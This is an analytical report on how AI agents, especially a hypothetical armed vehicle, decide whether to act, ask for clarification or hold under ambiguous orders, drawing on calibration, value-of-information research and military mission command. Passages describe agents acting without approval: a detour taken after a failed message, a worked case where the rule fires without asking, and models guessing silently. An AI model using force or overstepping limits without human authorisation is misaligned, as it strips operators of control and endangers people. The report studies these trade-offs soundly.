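Adaptive methods change the threshold while the agent works. A common rule adjusts the error rate used for calibration after every case:

next ε = current ε + γ × (target ε − miss)

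Here "miss" is 1 if the right option was missing from the set and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. With a target of 0.15 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the working error rate from 0.15 to 0.1075, so the agent becomes more cautious. A success raises it slightly, to 0.1575. Over a long run, the share of misses settles near the target even if conditions keep changing. This requires the agent to learn after each order whether the right option was in the set. If it asked, it learns this from the operator's answer. If it acted on a single option, it finds out only when somebody reports the mistake. The correction then helps with later orders but can't undo a mistake such as destroying a truck.

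*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), which applies KnowNo's formula to models that judge movements from images, has the same limit because it also relies on new cases resembling old ones. For a robot using such a model, a change in camera or lighting could matter as much as a change in vocabulary.

### A missing option or a wrong answer

KnowNo's "not listed" option protects the guarantee when the operator's reading is missing from the list. But if this happens often, the agent isn't much use, because the operator has to supply the action himself.

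Wang and colleagues measured how often the list of options contains a valid one when a team of robots is acting. They extended KnowNo by treating the whole team as one robot, so each option states what every member should do next. GPT-3.5 wrote four options at each step. The list contained a valid option in 95% of steps for one robot, 85% for two, 48% for three and 20% for ten. Longer lists barely helped, and the figure for three robots was still 48% with ten options.

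In S-ATLAS, each robot picks from a fixed list of 28 combinations of an action and an object, and the model scores all 28 instead of writing the options itself. The robots choose in turn, each seeing the earlier choices. The threshold comes from whole plans, as in KnowNo's multi-step method. A robot whose prediction set contains more than one action can ask the team to choose again in a different order before it asks a person for help. In two of five scenarios where a robot was unsure, one reordering removed the uncertainty.

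In tests with two robots, S-ATLAS asked for help much less often than a planner that scores every joint choice for the team. With Llama 2-7b, S-ATLAS had a help rate of 16% and the joint planner 62% at a target of 80%, rising to 29% and 88% at a target of 90%. With the newer Llama 3-8b, the rates were 1.4% and 13.4% at the 80% target, and 8% and 30% at the 90% target. The gap may come partly from counting single robots' decisions for S-ATLAS and joint decisions for the other planner, but it is too wide for that to explain all of it. On 110 missions with up to 15 robots, using GPT-3.5 and a target of 90%, S-ATLAS produced correct plans 94.59% of the time and asked for help on 4.44% of decisions. At that rate, ten robots that each take ten steps would ask four or five questions per mission. Because the missions were fairly explicit ("Deliver the potato to the sink"), these help rates reflect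 mistakes in planning more than doubt about what the person meant.

A fixed list of the six readings would suit the truck agent, because the model couldn't leave out the green truck. The list would still omit any reading the designer didn't foresee. It also depends on what the camera detects. Ren and colleagues state that their guarantee assumes the text given to the model describes all the relevant objects. If the detector misses the green truck, no option will include it.

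The guarantee also assumes that the operator picks the right option whenever it is offered. If the agent asks about 30 orders in 100 and the operator answers wrongly one time in ten, up to three more orders fail, and the success rate drops from 85% to about 82%. In a plan with several steps, a wrong answer can also affect later steps. Wang and colleagues note that their calibration sequences contain only correct decisions, so a wrong answer can lead the robots into situations that the calibration doesn't represent.

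An operator is more likely to answer wrongly when the prediction set includes bad options. In Liang and colleagues' comparison using GPT-4, 51% of KnowNo's prediction sets contained an option that didn't fit the instruction, and introspective planning reduced this to 27.5%. When all the instructions were safety-critical, 64% of KnowNo's sets contained an unsafe option. The operator has to notice and avoid such options, but Anthropic's paid testers seldom caught the dangerous command in their own prompts. Ren and colleagues suggest building human error into the calibration but leave that to future work.

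### Models that hide their probabilities

For models that hide their token probabilities, Sundarsingh and colleagues estimate the scores from repeated answers. Their system translates an order into linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until", and an ordinary planner then turns the formula into movements. The model builds the formula piece by piece. For each piece, the system takes these steps:

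1. It gives the model the same prompt ten times.
2. It discards answers that break the rules of the formal language.
3. It merges answers that mean nearly the same thing, such as "car" and "vehicle".
4. It uses each remaining answer's share of the total as its score.

Ten answers to the truck order might consist of five for "block the white truck", two for "obstruct the white truck" and three for "block the green truck". After the first two are merged, the white truck scores 0.7 and the green one 0.3. Both scores are above the earlier cut-off of 0.28, so the agent asks which truck to block.

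Ten answers allow scores only in steps of about a tenth, and Sundarsingh and colleagues point out that such coarse scores can lead to more questions. If the program merges "disable" and "destroy" as near-synonyms, it erases the difference that the operator most needs to settle. The number of samples and the merging rule must stay the same after calibration, because changing either changes the scores. A vendor's update to a closed model could also change the scores and invalidate the threshold without the owner knowing.

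Sundarsingh and colleagues also wanted to interrupt the user less. When GPT-4o has several candidate answers, a second model, DeepSeek v3, produces its own prediction set, and the system keeps only the answers that appear in both. It uses the answer if only one remains and asks the user if several do. The calibration takes the lower of the two models' scores for the right answer, so the guarantee holds for the two models used together.

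| Target | Models | Correct formulas | Pieces that needed the user | Formulas that needed the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | GPT-4o alone | 95.33% | 3.41% | 30% |
| | With DeepSeek v3 | 94.44% | 0% | 0% |
| 97% | GPT-4o alone | 97% | 4.03% | 36% |
| | With DeepSeek v3 | 96.77% | 0.279% | 2.5% |
| 99% | GPT-4o alone | 98.2% | 7.43% | 36.5% |
| | With DeepSeek v3 | 99.24% | 0.378% | 4% |

Each result comes from ten rounds of 20 test orders, so differences of about one percentage point in the share of correct formulas mean little. At a target of 99%, the share of formulas that required a question to the user fell from 36.5% to 4%, which is far too large a drop to be chance.

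Using two different models is a sensible way to catch translation errors, because they are less likely to make the same slip. It is a weaker check on what the operator meant, since both models have only the same words to interpret. Many of the test orders named numbered objects ("Never pick up crate 8"), which leaves little to ask about. If the operator means the green truck but only the white one is in both models' sets, the system blocks the white truck without asking, and this counts as one of the misses the guarantee allows. Calibration can correct for this if the past cases come from operators who meant different things by the same order, because the misses would lower the threshold until both trucks stayed in the sets. If one person with consistent habits labelled all the cases, the threshold will be too high for anyone who speaks differently.

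## Asking when the answer is worth the interruption

KnowNo's error rate counts all mistakes equally, whether the agent parks in the wrong place or destroys the wrong truck. The argument against relying on uncertainty alone is that it ignores how much a mistake would matter. An agent may have no idea which of two equally good parking spots the operator prefers, but asking would waste his time. If it is almost certain that he wants it to fire, even a small chance of being wrong is too much. On this view, the agent should ask when the expected benefit of the answer outweighs the burden of the interruption.

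### A rule for two readings

Suppose an order has two readings, and the agent gives the likelier one a probability of p. L is the loss from acting on the wrong reading, and c is the cost of asking, including any delay. If the agent acts on the likelier reading, it will be wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × L. If it asks and the operator answers correctly, it loses only c. It should therefore ask if

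(1 − p) × L > c

The harm from interruptions and mistakes must be measured in the same unit. If that unit is one interruption, c = 1 and L is the number of interruptions worth making to avoid one mistake.

| Doubt about the truck order | p | L | (1 − p) × L | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which side of the truck to park on | 0.7 | 2 | 0.6 | Act |
| Which truck to block | 0.7 | 10 | 3 | Ask |
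| Whether to fire at the truck | 0.98 | 1,000 | 20 | Ask |

The agent is equally unsure about where to park and which truck to block, so no single threshold on p could make it act in one case and ask in the other. The question about firing is the one most worth asking, even though the agent is nearly sure of the answer.

The rule can also be written as p < 1 − c/L, which gives a different threshold for each kind of mistake. The agent asks about firing unless it is more than 99.9% sure, and about which truck to block unless it is at least 90% sure. It never asks where to park, because the threshold there is 50% and the likelier of two readings can't fall below that.

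This simple version assumes that both mistakes are equally bad, which is unlikely when one reading is violent. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that the operator meant "destroy" and a 40% chance that he meant "block". Destroying a truck he wanted blocked is a loss of 1,000, and blocking one he wanted destroyed is a loss of 10. Destroying the truck, the likelier reading, has an expected loss of 400, while blocking it has an expected loss of 6, so an agent that can't ask should block it. If the agent can ask, the answer is worth 6, the expected loss it would avoid.

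The easiest action may even fit every interpretation of the instruction. If the vehicle can block both trucks by parking across the junction, the agent doesn't need to know which one the operator meant.

### Holding still as a third option

The agent can also do nothing for now, but this has its own loss, h, because the truck may drive away. The agent then compares (1 − p) × L for acting, c for asking and h for doing nothing, and picks the option with the smallest value.

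In the firing case, acting has a penalty of 20. Suppose that losing the truck has a penalty of 8. With a good radio link, asking has a penalty of 1, so the agent asks. If the link is so slow that the truck will be gone before the answer arrives, asking has a penalty of 9, which is 8 for the lost truck plus 1 for the interruption, so the agent does nothing. If the link is that slow but losing the truck has a penalty of 50, perhaps because the truck is carrying a bomb towards a base, acting has the lowest penalty and the agent fires without asking. People who think a person should make that choice reject the rule at this point.

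### Where the rule comes from

Decision theorists call the gain from an answer the value of information. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) trace the concept to a 1961 book by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer and a 1966 paper by Ronald Howard, and turn it into a rule for language-model agents. An early use was deciding whether to run an experiment before making a choice. An answer that removes all doubt has the highest possible value, called the expected value of perfect information. In the rule for two readings, this is (1 − p) × L.

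Eric Horvitz of Microsoft applied the same reasoning to software in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). In a mixed-initiative interface, either the user or the program can take the next step. His LookOut system, an email assistant, had to decide when to help schedule a meeting. Horvitz gave a value to each of four outcomes: the program acts or doesn't act, and the user has the goal or doesn't have it. These values determine how probable the goal must be before acting is better than doing nothing. If the program can also ask the user, and the outcomes of asking have their own values, there can be two thresholds. The program does nothing when the goal is improbable, asks in the middle range and acts when the goal is probable enough.

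People seem to follow the rule only roughly. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) gave 120 participants orders such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!", in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets, and had them rate how likely they were to respond in various ways. In some scenarios the possible mistakes were more serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Going from one possible meaning to two raised the rating for a clarifying question by an estimated 20 points out of 100, and going from two to three added nothing. A more serious possible mistake raised it by only 4 or 5 points. Participants also gave low ratings to doing nothing, but doing nothing is of little use in a kitchen.

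An experiment with 125 people fits the rule better. In it, a customer asks a bartender what drinks there are, and the bartender may not know what kind he wants. Participants who were unsure what the customer wanted tended to list everything when the menu was short and to ask him when it was long.

### Choosing which question to ask

With six readings, the agent could ask many different questions. Expected information gain compares them by how much each should reduce entropy, the measure of spread that Li and colleagues use:

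expected information gain = entropy now − average entropy after the answer

If all six readings are equally likely, the entropy is 2.58 bits. Asking "The white truck or the green one?" leaves three readings whatever the answer, or 1.58 bits, so the gain is 1 bit. Asking "Do you want me to destroy the white truck?" gains less information. There is a one in six chance of a yes, which settles everything, but a no leaves five readings, or 2.32 bits. On average 1.93 bits remain, for a gain of 0.65 bits.

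Information gain has the same flaw as an uncertainty threshold, because it doesn't account for how much the answer matters. Suppose the agent can't tell whether the operator wants the vehicle to face north or south once it has stopped. Both are equally likely, and a mistake means a loss of 0.1. The agent is also 98% sure that he wants it to fire, where a mistake means a loss of 1,000. Asking about direction gains a full bit of information, while asking about firing gains only 0.14 bits. An agent that maximises information gain would therefore ask about direction, which reduces the expected loss by 0.05, when asking about firing would reduce it by 20.

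Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, start from the same definition, applied to everything a user might want. They point out that an agent can't compute it directly, because goals and answers are free text and there is no finite list to average over. In training, however, they know the user's true goal, so they use a substitute:

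score = log-probability of the true goal after the answer − log-probability of the true goal before the question

Both terms are averages over the tokens of the written goal, so a long goal doesn't distort the score. For example, the true goal might be "block the green truck". The model gives the goal's tokens an average log-probability of −1.2 before asking and −0.9 after the operator says "the green one", so the question scores 0.3. Asking nothing scores exactly zero. Asking whether the operator wants a report afterwards would score about zero, or less than zero if the extra text makes the true goal harder to predict.

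An agent in use doesn't know the true goal, so it can't calculate this score. Deng and colleagues use the score as a reward for training a separate model that asks the questions. They also varied how many questions this model could ask during τ-bench's customer-service tasks. As they raised the limit, average success rose from about 15% to over 21%, then levelled off or fell. They attribute the plateau or decline to redundant exchanges distracting the agent. If they are right, c should include harm to the agent's own work, even when the operator has plenty of time.

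### Agents that calculate the value of an answer

Dong and colleagues have the model assign probabilities to a list of possible goals. For each candidate question, the model predicts the answers the user might give, revises the goal probabilities for each answer and finds the action that would then be best. Averaging the expected values of these actions over the possible answers gives the expected value of asking. From this, the agent subtracts the expected value of acting now and a penalty for asking. It asks the question with the highest result, or acts if no result is above zero.

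One experiment used a guessing game to test an agent that asks only when the answer is worth the interruption. Identifying the right animal was worth 1 point, and identifying a patient's disease was worth 10. The penalty per question was the same for both, but that agent kept asking about the disease for several rounds after an agent with a confidence threshold had stopped.

They then varied the penalty for asking a question and compared the agent with the best of many fixed rules at each penalty. These are the results with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

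| Cost per question | Best fixed rule | Its score | Value-of-information score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Ask until 90% confident | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Ask until 90% confident | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Always ask five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Ask until 50% confident | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Never ask | 0 | −0.96 |

The best fixed rule depends on the penalty for asking a question, so an owner who uses one has to search for a new rule whenever the penalty changes. The value-of-information agent needed only the new penalty. But it lost when the penalty was high. At 0.20 it would have done better by never asking, which suggests that the model overestimated the value of the answers. Dong and colleagues found the model's stated probabilities less reliable for diseases than for animals.

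In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) let the model write the possible actions and questions instead of supplying them in advance. Their method, REVOIR, also generates the possible intentions behind a request and simulates the user's replies. On cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, it satisfied about half of the preferences, nearly as many as an agent that always asked, with one-eleventh as many questions. On ambiguous factual questions, they also tested a version that maximised information gain. With GPT-5.4-mini, this version gave answers of similar quality to REVOIR's but asked noticeably more questions.

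Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also consider users who can correct the agent after it acts. Correcting a mistake may take the user no more effort than answering a question, and if the agent guessed right, the user has to do neither. When they allowed corrections in the factual task, REVOIR was the only method that made fewer demands on the user in total, counting both questions and corrections. In the rule, an easy correction makes L small. If the vehicle parks in front of the wrong truck, the operator can tell it to move while the right truck is still there, but he can't correct a shot.

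Both methods look only one question ahead, which can make them miss useful questions. Suppose the truck agent will hold still unless it knows both which truck and which verb the operator meant. Neither answer alone would change what it does, so each question appears worthless and the agent never asks. Asking both at once solves this case, but a longer exchange could run into the same problem. Both groups also tested their methods on simulated replies, so it is unclear how well they predict a busy person's replies.

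### Measuring which gaps matter

Pu and colleagues built LHAW to measure how much missing information matters in long tasks and how much agents gain by asking for it. They took 188 tasks from three existing benchmarks, covering office work, software repairs and jobs that use many tools. They chose tasks on which agents did reasonably well with full instructions, so that later failures would be due to the missing information. They then made 285 incomplete versions of these tasks in three steps.

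1. A model splits the instructions into pieces that concern the goal, the constraints, the inputs or the background. It scores each piece for criticality (how much harm a wrong value would do) and guessability (how easily an agent could work it out).
2. The model deletes one or two pieces and tidies the sentence. One payroll task loses the instruction to calculate each employee's total earnings, but still asks for a spreadsheet with a "Total Earnings" column.
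3. Agents attempt each version several times without being able to ask, and the researchers sort the versions by how the attempts end.

They rank the pieces by multiplying criticality by (1 − guessability). This is much like (1 − p) × L, with guessability as p, the chance of a correct guess, and criticality as L, the loss.

The final set has 121 outcome-critical versions, in which every attempt failed. Another 94 are divergent, meaning some attempts succeeded but they ended in different states. The remaining 70 are benign, because every attempt succeeded in the same way. Pu and colleagues dropped versions in which the deletion had created a different task. If "find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users", an agent that lists everyone has followed the new instruction.

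They then gave agents a tool for asking a simulated user, who knew the missing information and answered only questions about it. On the tool-use tasks, the tool raised the success rate of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from 14% to 70% on outcome-critical versions. The rate rose only from 73% to 77% on divergent versions, and from 90% to 100% on benign ones, a difference of two tasks. Asking helped mainly with the gaps that made every attempt fail.

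The next table covers all 100 incomplete tool-use tasks. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds. The last column shows the gain in percentage points divided by the number of questions asked.

| Model | Full instructions | Incomplete, cannot ask | Incomplete, can ask | Gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 0.16 |
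| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 0.15 |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points from asking questions, but GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as many. Which model is better depends on c, the burden each question puts on the user. If a question is almost no burden, the two models gain equally from asking, but a supervisor watching twenty agents will notice the extra questions from GPT-5.2.

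The value of an answer also depends on the agent that receives it. On the software repairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 79% of the incomplete tasks whether or not it could ask. GPT-5.2 solved 69% when it could not ask and 91% when it could.

To test whether a model responds to the cost of asking, Pu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a note about the user's situation. When the note described a supervisor who was available to answer, the model asked 266 questions, and the answers raised its average progress through the tasks by 25.6 points. When the note described a busy executive, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. That is about 0.13 points per question for the executive, while the 142 additional questions to the supervisor added only about 0.06 points each. The rule predicts this pattern if the model drops its least valuable questions first. The model responded to a description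 of the cost in words, without a number for c. None of these scores subtracts the cost of a question, and Pu and colleagues leave to later work a full rule for weighing a question's value against its cost.

They also tried replacing information with vague words instead of deleting it. In a test on the office tasks, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 19.2% of the time with vague words and 29.6% of the time with deletions. Agents given a phrase like "the file" often assumed they knew which file it meant. "Stop" in the truck order could mislead an agent the same way, because the sentence looks complete.

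### Who supplies the numbers

The main objection to the rule is that someone must put numbers on L and c, and the model must estimate p. An owner may know what a wrong flight booking costs but have no figure for destroying a truck with people inside. The harm to those people counts only if whoever sets L includes it. The burden of a question, c, also changes from minute to minute, since an operator under attack has less attention to spare than one on a quiet watch.

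Supporters reply that any fixed threshold already contains these numbers. An agent that asks whenever p is below a threshold t behaves as if

L / c = 1 / (1 − t)

A confidence threshold of 0.85 treats every mistake as about seven times as bad as an interruption, whether the action is trivial or serious. An owner who picks that threshold is making this judgment, probably without noticing. Writing down L, the harm from a mistake, and c, the harm from an interruption, at least lets other people see the judgment and object to it.

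Only the ratio of L to c matters, so the owner can ask how many unnecessary questions he would accept to prevent one mistake of a given kind. A rough estimate is often enough. When the agent is 98% sure about firing, for example, it asks whenever L is more than 50 times c, so the owner doesn't have to decide whether the mistake is worth a thousand interruptions or a million.

The reply is weaker for p. With L at 1,000, the agent acts without asking if it is more than 99.9% sure. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 99.95% to orders that it gets right only 98% of the time. The agent then calculates an expected loss of 0.5 and acts, but the true expected loss is 20. To check a claim of 99.9% with 95% confidence, the owner would need to see the model handle about 3,000 labelled orders of that kind without a mistake, and Ren and colleagues used 400. The rule therefore needs the most accurate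 probabilities where mistakes are worst, and those probabilities are the hardest to test.

An owner can protect himself by capping p at the level his tests support. After 400 orders without a mistake, that cap is about 99.3%, so the agent would ask whenever a mistake is more than about 130 times as bad as an interruption. Like Li and colleagues' rule, the cap doesn't help with a reading the model never generates.

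## Acting on the most likely meaning of an order

People who hold the third position want a capable agent to act like a good human subordinate, who works out what his superior most likely meant, looks up what he can, and asks only when he is stuck. Such a subordinate seldom puts numbers on p, L and c before deciding whether to interrupt.

### Why a capable subordinate seldom asks

"Stop the truck at the north crossing" can be read six ways, but a soldier who has stood at that crossing all week may see only one. If every vehicle halts there for inspection, he steps into the road and holds up his hand. If he asked whether to destroy the truck, his superior would wonder whether he understood his job. Speakers leave out what they expect the listener to know, so a list of possible readings can make an order look more ambiguous than it is.

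An agent working this way first infers the purpose of the order from the setting and earlier instructions. It then checks any available camera, map or database, and looks for an action that suits every likely reading. If the likely readings still require different actions, it acts on the most likely one and states what it has assumed. It asks a question only if no reading is clearly more likely than the others.

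Some results from the earlier tests favour this approach. Li and colleagues traced about nine in ten information needs in customer service to the world, and in about a quarter of Pu and colleagues' incomplete instructions, the missing details made no difference to the outcome. An agent that asked about every gap would often interrupt its user unnecessarily.

People who take this position don't defend silent guesses. A capable subordinate notices that he has made a choice and reports it, but most models in the experiments guess without any sign of noticing.

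### Commander's intent

Armies expect their orders to be incomplete. The U.S. Army's *ADP 6-0* (2019), a manual on command, assumes that war is chaotic, so no plan covers everything and no single person can make every important decision. The subordinate on the spot often knows more than his commander. The Army therefore uses mission command, in which the commander says what result he wants and why, and the subordinate decides how to achieve it. The idea owes much to Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857. Moltke thought that a commander who keeps intervening takes on so much of other people's work that he can no longer do all of his own.

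The commander's intent is a statement of an operation's purpose and end state, which subordinates use to decide what to do when their orders don't fit the situation. It should be no longer than a brief paragraph, and soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it.

Suppose the intent behind the truck order is "Keep the north road closed until our convoy has passed at noon. We need the townspeople on our side." Damaging a truck would work against the second sentence, so two readings remain, blocking the white truck or blocking the green one. The uncertainty falls from 2.58 bits to 1. Since the road should be closed to both trucks, the vehicle can park across it without asking.

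A different intent may help much less. An agent told that "no rocket launcher leaves the valley" knows why a truck matters, but not which truck carries the launcher or whether it has permission to fire.

Under the manual, subordinates have a duty to act on their own initiative when their orders no longer apply. If there is time, they try to tell the commander about the new situation and recommend a course of action. If they can't reach him, or an opportunity is about to pass, they must depart from the order. If they are unsure whether to call him or seize the opportunity, they should act, as long as they can stay within his intent. This is nearly the opposite of asking whenever uncertainty is high.

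The U.S. Army gives the example of the paratroopers who landed in Sicily in July 1943. Winds of up to 40 knots scattered them far from their drop zones. Small groups attacked nearby enemy forces, cut communication lines and set up roadblocks, and the most exaggerated German reports put their number at ten times the true figure. But these soldiers had a simple purpose and were looking for German and Italian forces, whereas an agent choosing between two similar trucks in a town can still pick the wrong one even if its purpose is just as clear.

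An order that events have overtaken is also different from one that the subordinate never understood. The paratroopers knew what their commanders wanted before the wind made the plan impossible, but an agent that sees six possible readings of an order may not know what the user wants. Armies deal with misunderstood orders before the troops leave.

### Restating the order before leaving

In a back-brief, subordinates explain an order back to the commander who gave it. *Types of Rehearsals*, a US Army training text, describes two uses. At the meeting where they receive the order, subordinates repeat what the commander wants and why, including any tasks he only implied. They shouldn't leave until they can do this. Once they have a plan, they explain how they will carry out the order, ideally at a place overlooking the terrain.

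Some military writers call the first of these a confirmation brief. In Marine Corps University's *8-23 Brief Purpose*, a commander explains that it lets him find gaps in the plan and differences between his plan and his subordinates' plans. At Nasiriyah in Iraq in 2003, units relied on radio without briefing each other face to face. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them from the US Army Research Laboratory, blame this for misunderstandings and poor coordination. The confusion ended with an American aircraft attacking a Marine unit.

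Even a famous example of broad discretion included a back-brief. In April 1864, during the American Civil War, Ulysses S. Grant told William T. Sherman what he wanted done, left the method to him, and asked for his plan as early as possible. Six days later Sherman sent the plan and restated the aim in his own words.

An agent's back-brief would have to state which meaning it has chosen instead of repeating the order. For example, it could say, "I will block the road with the vehicle. I will not fire. If there is more than one truck, I will block them all." The operator can object to any of these sentences before the vehicle moves, and can also ask what the agent would do in other cases, such as if the truck turned round.

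*Types of Rehearsals* warns that talking through a plan exposes fewer problems than practising it, yet reports that 38% of task forces at the Army's combat training centres only talked through theirs. An agent could practise the order in simulation many times before launch, and the operator could watch for runs in which it did something he hadn't meant.

The back-brief makes it seem more reasonable to ask few questions in the field, since a subordinate has already asked some at the start. For the same reason, soldiers' silence during an operation doesn't show that an agent can skip questions altogether. Some doubts will arise only later. An operator can settle what "stop" means before launch, but if nobody has seen the second truck yet, he can't say which one he wants and can at most give a rule for that case.

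### Commanding a machine instead of controlling it

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad et al., 2026) argues that armies should extend mission command to machines. Much of the debate about autonomous weapons has centred on "meaningful human control", which the paper defines broadly as direct oversight by an operator who can intervene. It objects that constant oversight depends on a communications link the enemy can attack, and that waiting for a person gives up the machine's speed. Armies also already assign responsibility through command. Under "meaningful human command", the machine would act on its own within limits set by a commander's intent.

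They illustrate this with a fictional uncrewed ground vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The vehicle offers the commander three routes, and he chooses one through partial cover. He tells it to put concealment before speed and to notify him with a recommendation if leaving the route would add more than 5% to the journey time. The vehicle gives a back-brief and sets off.

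It soon slows down because it is raising dust. This adds 2 to 3% to the journey, so it only informs the commander. Then it meets a fallen tree, and going around it would add 7%. It sends him a message, learns that the message did not arrive, and takes the detour anyway. The commander receives the notification partway through the detour and approves.

Before it leaves, this vehicle asks the commander to compare the routes, adjust the trade-offs between them and set numerical limits, so it has to guess much less than the truck agent does.

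"Notify me with a recommendation" is still ambiguous. It could mean that the vehicle should tell the commander and carry on, or that it should wait for his approval. Hepworth and colleagues describe the detour as initially unapproved, which suggests the second reading. The link fails before anyone clarifies the instruction, and the commander happens to agree with what the vehicle did. The vignette would be a harder test if he had wanted it to wait. The vehicle could also have turned back from the detour, unlike the truck agent, which can't undo a shot.

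The US armed forces have begun to plan for AI that initiates actions. Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that the Pentagon had revised its doctrine on joint targeting, the procedures US forces use to decide what to fire at. Officials approved the revision in April without announcing it. According to the document, people currently initiate actions, but a new chapter describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of warfare and rivals' advances may require completely autonomous systems.

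The same document warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and it keeps commanders responsible. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The Pentagon has not released the document, so outsiders depend on Bloomberg's quotations. The quoted passages describe a possible future and don't authorise an agent to act on its own reading of an order today. US policy still requires designs that let people exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force.

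A person who gives an ambiguous order only has to answer if the agent asks what he meant, but if it acts while he monitors it, he has to notice any misreading and object in time. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports on a September 2026 hearing in Washington where critics raised the problem of speed.

Under mission command, human subordinates similarly report what they intend to do wherever possible, then do it unless the commander refuses. An agent could do the same, which would save the operator from answering every message. But the report has to state the agent's choice, and a refusal has to be able to reach the agent. If someone jams the link just after the agent reports that it will fire on the white truck, the agent could mistake the silence for consent.

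### When the link fails

One argument for acting on the most likely meaning of an order is that an agent can't ask a person it can't reach. At Goose Green in 1982, during the Falklands War, communication problems and confusion made it hard for British forces to judge how the battle was going, according to Madison and colleagues. They expect the rise of AI to disrupt communications further. Hepworth and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Baltzer and others on the vulnerability of continuous, high-bandwidth links with uncrewed systems. They give no figure for how often such links fail or for how long, and the case for guessing is much weaker if most interruptions last ten seconds than if they last an hour.

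An agent that has lost contact has at least four options.

| Fallback | What the truck agent does | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Stays near the crossing and keeps trying to reach the operator | The truck leaves, or the enemy finds a stationary vehicle |
| Return | Drives back towards its base or the last place with a signal | The truck leaves, and the way back may be dangerous |
| End the task | Stops and makes its weapon safe | The truck leaves, and the enemy may capture the vehicle |
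| Act on the best guess | Carries out the likeliest reading | It acts on the wrong truck, or does the wrong thing to the right one |

Each of the first three options may let the truck escape, but only the last can destroy the wrong truck. Losing the link means the agent can't ask, but all four options remain, so the lost link alone isn't a reason to guess. The agent should still compare the expected loss from guessing with the loss from doing nothing.

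Suppose the agent is 90% sure of its reading, and letting the truck escape is a loss of 8. If the reading is "block the white truck" and a mistake is a loss of 10, guessing has an expected loss of 1, which is less than 8, so the agent should block it. If the reading is "destroy the white truck" and a mistake is a loss of 1,000, guessing has an expected loss of 100, which is more than 8, so the agent should hold.

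The agent can also combine the options by blocking the road, keeping the trucks in view and continuing to try to reach the operator. It is still guessing what the operator meant, but he can correct it when the link returns.

An enemy can exploit any fallback he knows about. He can halt all the vehicles with a jammer if they hold whenever they lose contact, and supporters of guessing are right that this would be a serious weakness. But if the vehicles have more freedom to use force when they lose contact, he can choose when they fire without supervision, perhaps while civilians are on the road. Hepworth and colleagues call their vehicle's extra freedom after the failed message a "failsafe-mode action", though engineers normally use "fail-safe" for a system that falls back to a safer state.

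A commander can reduce both dangers by setting a separate fallback for each kind of action before launch. Without contact, the truck agent might be allowed to drive, observe and block the road, but not to fire.

### Eighteen questions an hour

Questions can be a problem even when the link works. If one operator supervises 12 vehicles, each vehicle makes six decisions an hour, and its agent asks a question about 25% of them, the operator gets 18 questions an hour.

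12 × 6 × 0.25 = 18 questions an hour

That is one question every 200 seconds. The operator has to look at the picture from that vehicle and remember what it was doing before he can answer. Questions occupy 30% of his time if this takes 60 seconds, and 75% if it takes 150 seconds.

Questions also bunch up. If they arrive at random and each takes the same time, T, the average wait before the operator starts on a new one is

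wait = ρ × T / (2 × (1 − ρ))

where ρ is the share of his time that questions occupy. At 60 seconds per question, the average wait is about 13 seconds. At 150 seconds it is 225 seconds, and the operator then needs another 150 to answer. A truck could leave the crossing long before that. In combat the bunching would probably be worse, because one ambush can give several vehicles something to ask about at once.

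The 25% is an assumption, and the rates in the earlier experiments varied widely. KnowNo's food-sorting robot asked at 58% of its steps. At that rate, these 12 vehicles would ask about 42 questions an hour. The S-ATLAS robots, which had clearer orders than the truck agent, asked questions about 4.44% of their decisions, which would mean about three an hour here.

Frequent questions may also make the answers worse. Anthropic's testers were much less likely to catch a dangerous command after fifty or more prompts, and an operator who gets 18 questions an hour reaches his fiftieth in under three hours. If he tires in the same way, he will be less likely to notice what is wrong with the question about firing after answering many about parking. This is a better reason to ask rarely than the lost time, because asking too often would make the questions less effective as a safeguard.

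The number of vehicles per operator is a choice, however. With six vehicles instead of 12, the questions fall to nine an hour. A back-brief can remove more of them. If two-thirds of the 18 questions concern standing matters, such as what "stop" means or how close to park, one conversation before launch cuts the total to six an hour, or one every ten minutes. (Nobody has measured what share of real questions a briefing would settle, so two-thirds is only an illustration.)

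The workload also doesn't determine which questions the agent should drop. If two of the 18 questions are about firing, an agent that asks only those two interrupts the operator every half hour on average. An agent that asks only when no reading of the order is clearly the most likely might drop those two, if it is nearly sure that the operator wants it to fire.

### What a human subordinate shares with his commander

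The U.S. Army relies on subordinates to fill gaps in orders after years of giving them the same doctrine, education and professional language. Through repeated, realistic training, a commander learns how his subordinates interpret his orders. Commanders and subordinates build trust through shared experience, and the Army warns that their shared understanding fades unless they maintain it.

It doesn't always work between people either. The U.S. Army published *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command* while preparing the 2019 manual. In it, General Townsend of the Army's training command said that many in the Army found mission command "confusing or insincere".

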